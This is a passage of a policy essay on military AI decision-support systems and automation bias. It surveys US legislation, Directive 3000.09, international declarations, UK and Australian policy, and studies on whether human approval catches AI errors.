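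The Senate committee's version is more detailed about what a system must do. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each selected target. The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. The text bans using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not ban using AI to help choose nuclear targets.

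For over-reliance, the repository may be the most valuable part, because it could show how often staff catch a wrong recommendation in time. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses for this reason. The House Armed Services Committee's text also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes adding independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Staff will report their own mistakes only if doing so doesn't end their careers, and no bill can guarantee that by itself.

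By early December 2026 the 2027 act had not become law, and Liang described the Senate provisions' path as uncertain. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the President ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The rewrite could extend the directive to decision support or loosen its requirements. Testing may suffer whatever the text says, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that the Senate wants to put in charge of realistic tests by two thirds.

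On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. If they are right, extending the current directive's requirement of human judgement to advisory software would not solve the main problem.

### What governments have agreed internationally

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the text that addresses over-reliance most directly. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't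 specify how much training is enough or how to tell whether it has worked.

In the long-running UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the draft text that governments were negotiating in 2025 also included measures to reduce automation bias among the weapons' operators. Those talks are about weapons, so a system that advises a commander falls outside them for the same reason it falls outside Directive 3000.09.

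The UN General Assembly opened a separate track in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and report back. Decision support is one of those uses. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office in October, described follow-up UN discussions on opportunities, risks and practical ways to reduce the risks. Nearly two years after the resolution, governments were therefore still building a common understanding and had not begun to negotiate binding limits.

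An international rule on over-reliance would be hard to verify because inspectors can't watch how long an officer spends reviewing a system's advice. Governments could more easily share information about their training and testing, or agree to call each other before acting on an AI system's warning.

### Britain and Australia

The British Ministry of Defence relies on individual staff to check AI-generated text and, as Thomas reported, keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents. Without a record, the ministry can't compare papers written with and without AI to find out whether staff are catching the errors. A box on each document's cover sheet to mark AI use would be a simple first step. The ministry's AI ethics panel, which could have asked about these checks and records, has reportedly been idle since December 2025.

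For weapons, a 2022 policy promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. Drone Wars UK calls that wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". A flexible standard is defensible because an incoming missile and a parked lorry need different amounts of checking, but outsiders can't tell whether the ministry is meeting it. Ministers are now reconsidering even that commitment. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove that person when required.

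Australia's defence department adopted a Defence AI Policy in March 2026, which is too new to judge by its results.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Most of these rules assume that a trained person who must approve an action will stop a bad one. People sometimes do. Petrov doubted his satellites, someone caught the false report on the Chinese ship before the boarding, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. A person can also know things the system doesn't.

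Removing human review would be rash on present evidence, but adding it doesn't automatically improve the result. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and an officer rejects 4 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The officer prevents 4 mistakes but adds 9, raising the total from 10 to 15. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. Counting mistakes can mislead in war, however, because wrongly striking a school is far worse than missing a chance to hit a depot.

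Expertise gives some protection against over-reliance, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a classification for each mammogram.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
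| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong, despite being qualified and doing a familiar task. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The training studies described above suggest that training can reduce the bias, but the rules seem to rely on a stronger claim.

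Critics argue that the person in the loop is mainly there to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash. They take responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit this description well, since the army had trained them to trust software with known faults and they had about a minute to act. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* adds that AI is harder to control than a fleet of tanks because AI forms part of how people think about the decision.

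Yet responsibility can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students were less likely than the others to act on wrong advice or miss what the automation didn't flag. So naming an accountable person, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, can reduce errors as well as assign blame, but only if that person can act differently. An officer who has 72 seconds per target and no access to the sources can't check more carefully, even if she will have to answer for the result.

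The critics are therefore right about many current arrangements for human approval, though they would be wrong to say that a person can never add protection. A rule could require that approvers have enough time to check, evidence that didn't come from the system, and the authority to refuse without penalty. It could also require the ministry to plant errors and report how many its approvers caught, at least to a parliamentary committee, because approval that catches only 1 error in 20 can't credibly be called a safeguard.

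The minister in the border case has several advantages over a targeting officer: days to decide, several advisers and the power to ask for another satellite pass. But Directive 3000.09 and the UN weapons talks concentrate on the officer who fires. Nobody is required to tell the minister that a model wrote the first draft of the paper she is reading, and unless someone does, she can't know that she is a human in the loop.
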